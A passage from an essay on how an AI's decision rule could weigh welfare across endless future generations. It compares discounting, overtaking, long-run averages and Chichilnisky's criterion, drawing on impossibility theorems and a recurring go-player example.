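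So any rule a programmer could write must leave some pairs of futures unranked, or give up equal treatment or the Pareto condition. Zame also claimed that even the indescribable rankings would treat almost all pairs as ties. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to this claim but confirm his other theorems. The counterexample itself relies on the axiom of choice. Dubey and Laguzzi show that mathematically well-behaved rankings, which probably include any practical rule, do leave most pairs tied or unranked.

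This is less of a problem for an AI than it sounds, because "most" here refers to all possible infinite lists, and nearly all of those have no pattern. An AI choosing between a hospital and a sea wall would compare futures that differ in an orderly way, and quite simple rules can rank many of those.

### What the alternatives cost

The best-known of these rules is overtaking. The AI keeps a running total of welfare for each future and prefers the one whose total eventually stays ahead by at least some minimum amount. Under this rule, the go player should play quickly. But 201 weeks of lessons are also better than 200, 202 are better than 201, and so on, so he can compare his plans but none is best.

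Overtaking also leaves some futures unranked. If one policy is a unit ahead after the first century, a unit behind after the second, and keeps alternating forever, neither overtakes the other. Its rankings can also depend on the order of births. Suppose a policy gives one unit to each of infinitely many people and takes one from each of infinitely many others. The running total rises forever if two people who gain are born for every one who loses, but it falls forever if the same people are born in a different order, with two losers for every gainer. The AI also cannot turn overtaking into a score, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

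Another rule compares plans by their average welfare per period over the long run. This does give the go player a best plan. If he takes lessons more and more rarely, say in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, he eventually wins almost every game and spends almost no time studying, so his average approaches 120 units a week, the highest possible. But a long-run average ignores anything temporary. An AI that used it would be indifferent between preventing a thousand years of misery and allowing it, as long as people recovered afterwards.

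A designer could instead have the AI plan for a finite period, then for longer and longer ones, and check whether its choice stops changing. For many decisions it would, but the go player's choice keeps changing. He would study for 239 weeks if he had 40 years and for 565 weeks if he had a thousand years. If he concluded that he should study forever when his time is unlimited, he would have chosen the worst possible plan.

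Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes two conditions: neither the present nor the future may dictate society's choices. Discounting breaks the first if welfare in each period has an upper limit, because once one future is ahead by a large enough margin, nothing that happens later can change the ranking. Long-run averages break the second. Her criterion adds together a discounted total and a separate term for the distant future. In a simple case, the value of a future is

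V = Σ βᵗ × uₜ + c × (the level that welfare approaches in the long run)

where c is the weight on the long run.

This compromise can leave an AI with no best time to act, though it seems sensible. Suppose the AI can, once, give up 100 units of welfare to raise welfare by one unit in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, the benefit is worth 20 units when the AI acts, so the discounted part of the formula is a loss of 80. If c is 10, the long-run part is a gain of 10. Delay shrinks the loss but not the gain, so the total value is −70 if the AI acts at once, 3.0 if it acts in fifty years, 9.4 if it acts in a hundred, and 0 if it never acts. Waiting another year is always better, but waiting forever loses the whole benefit, which puts the AI in much the same position as the go player.

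### Theorems in favour of discounting

Some results support discounting more directly. Koopmans showed that if a ranking of endless futures is continuous and places a future higher whenever any generation gains, it must favour earlier welfare over later welfare in at least some cases. When the ranking adds up weighted welfare, a steady level of welfare has a finite total only if the weights have a finite total, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. If each generation also applies the same rule to its successors and keeps to its plans, the weights must be exponential. The economist Geir Asheim set out several theorems of this kind in 2010, some of which add a term for the distant future as Chichilnisky does.

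However, Asheim also co-wrote *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, which describes Koopmans' conditions as seemingly compelling but the results of discounting as hard to justify. The paper proposes a mild condition of fairness towards the future. If the present generation is better off than all later ones, and would remain so after a sacrifice that helps all of them, the sacrifice should not count as making things worse overall. Discounting can violate this condition. Suppose welfare is 100 this year and 10 in every later year, and a sacrifice would change these to 90 and 10.4. At a 5% discount rate, the later gains are worth only 8 units today, less than the 10 given up, so a discounting AI would reject the sacrifice.

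The philosopher Jeffrey Russell has argued that discounted utilitarianism satisfies more of the principles we would like than other versions of utilitarianism do. One of his theorems concerns three of them:

- Separability: people whom a choice doesn't affect should not influence it.
- Stochastic dominance: a gamble is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.
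- Compensation: enough good far away can always make up for harm nearby, and the reverse.

No ranking can satisfy all three. An exponential discounter can reject compensation as a requirement, because if each year's welfare is limited, gains in sufficiently distant years can never make up for a serious loss today. An AI that gave every future life the same 1% weight would still accept compensation, so it would still face the conflict.

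That is a real advantage, because related problems arise even when only finitely many people will ever live, as long as there is no limit on how many there might be. But giving up compensation is a large concession. Some harms today would then outweigh any benefit to people in the distant future, even if preventing those harms meant misery for everyone born after a certain date.

### Does the future have to be endless?

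Yudkowsky thought that the designers who wanted a thousand-year cut-off should look for better mathematics instead. The impossibility theorems show that no explicit rule can rank every pair of endless futures, treat generations equally and respect every gain. Better mathematics could still produce rules that leave fewer important choices unranked.

Tim Tyler told a defender of discounting, "You seem obsessed with infinity," and asked about the heat death of the universe. He also repeated his point about limited foresight. The defender answered that practical calculations are supposed to approximate an ideal one. If the ideal total is infinite for every option, an approximation to it can't guide a choice.

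This answer is incomplete because an AI only needs to estimate the difference between its options, which can be finite even if both totals are infinite. In the version of the go example with strokes and insights, the benefit of a lesson fades by about 18% a year. Over an endless future, it adds up to about 250 units. The player should take the lesson because that is more than the 74 he gives up for it, but he would not go on studying forever. Tyler's point therefore holds when an action's effects fade, but not when they last, as they do if the AI prevents extinction.

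A better reply is that an AI should add up expected welfare, and the expected future may be finite because humanity might die out. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that if the expected number of people who ever live is finite, and each person's welfare has upper and lower limits, ranking options by expected total welfare is consistent and counts everyone equally. The go player with a 5% chance of dying each year stops studying after 183 weeks, almost the same time as with a 5% discount rate, although he still counts a win in full whenever he is alive to enjoy it.

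Lattimore and Hutter extend this approach to artificial agents. They prove that an agent that doesn't discount has a best policy if it has a finite set of actions, the reward at each step is bounded, and the reward it can still expect shrinks towards zero as time passes. They call the approach elegant because designers can represent risk and delay in the AI's model of the world rather than in its values.

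However, even if humanity is certain to end some day, its expected lifespan can be infinite. A commenter on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* describes someone who has a 1/2 chance of living two years, a 1/4 chance of living four, a 1/8 chance of living eight and so on. This person will certainly die, but each possibility adds one year to their expected lifespan, so it is infinite.

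An AI could run into this problem without any strange gamble. If it is unsure of the yearly risk of extinction in the way that leads to hyperbolic discounting, humanity's chance of surviving t years is 1/(1+kt). With k at 1%, humanity's expected survival is 240 years within the next thousand and 921 within the next million. The figure grows more and more slowly, but without limit. The AI can avoid this if it is confident that the yearly risk will never fall below some minimum. Even a minimum of one in a billion limits the expected future to a billion years.

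That assumption is plausible, given asteroids, dying stars and everything we don't know about physics. But an AI that gave even a tiny probability to an endless future would again calculate an infinite expected value. Even discounting doesn't fully prevent this if the population might grow faster than the discount rate forever.

### Is convenience evidence about value?

Discounting makes endless sums of welfare finite, but this doesn't show that a person in 2200 matters less than a person in 2100. Similarly, a court that had to divide a fund among more claimants than it could count could make the case manageable by hearing only people whose surnames begin with A to M, but that would give us no reason to think the others had weaker claims.

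Treating generations equally conflicts with ranking every future only when a choice affects infinitely many generations. An AI deciding whether to seal the waste store before it leaks in 2200 can count the people a leak would injure, give each full weight and reach an answer. A defender of discounting could reply that a moral principle must be possible to follow, so if no usable rule treats endlessly many generations equally and also ranks every future, perhaps we should doubt that equal treatment is a duty. This is a fair objection if equal treatment is meant to cover every conceivable case.

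Koopmans and Diamond seem to have made a similar distinction about their own theorems. According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, Koopmans set up his conditions to study one consumer's impatience, and Diamond later argued that the results should not decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

The technical argument also justifies only a tiny discount rate, because any positive rate makes the total value of a steady stream of welfare finite. At a rate of one part in a million a year, an endless stream of one unit a year is worth about a million units, and the go player stops studying after 24 years. A life a thousand years from now would have 99.9% of the weight of a life today. A designer who wanted discounting only to keep the sums finite could use that rate, and would need another argument for a rate of 1% or 5%.
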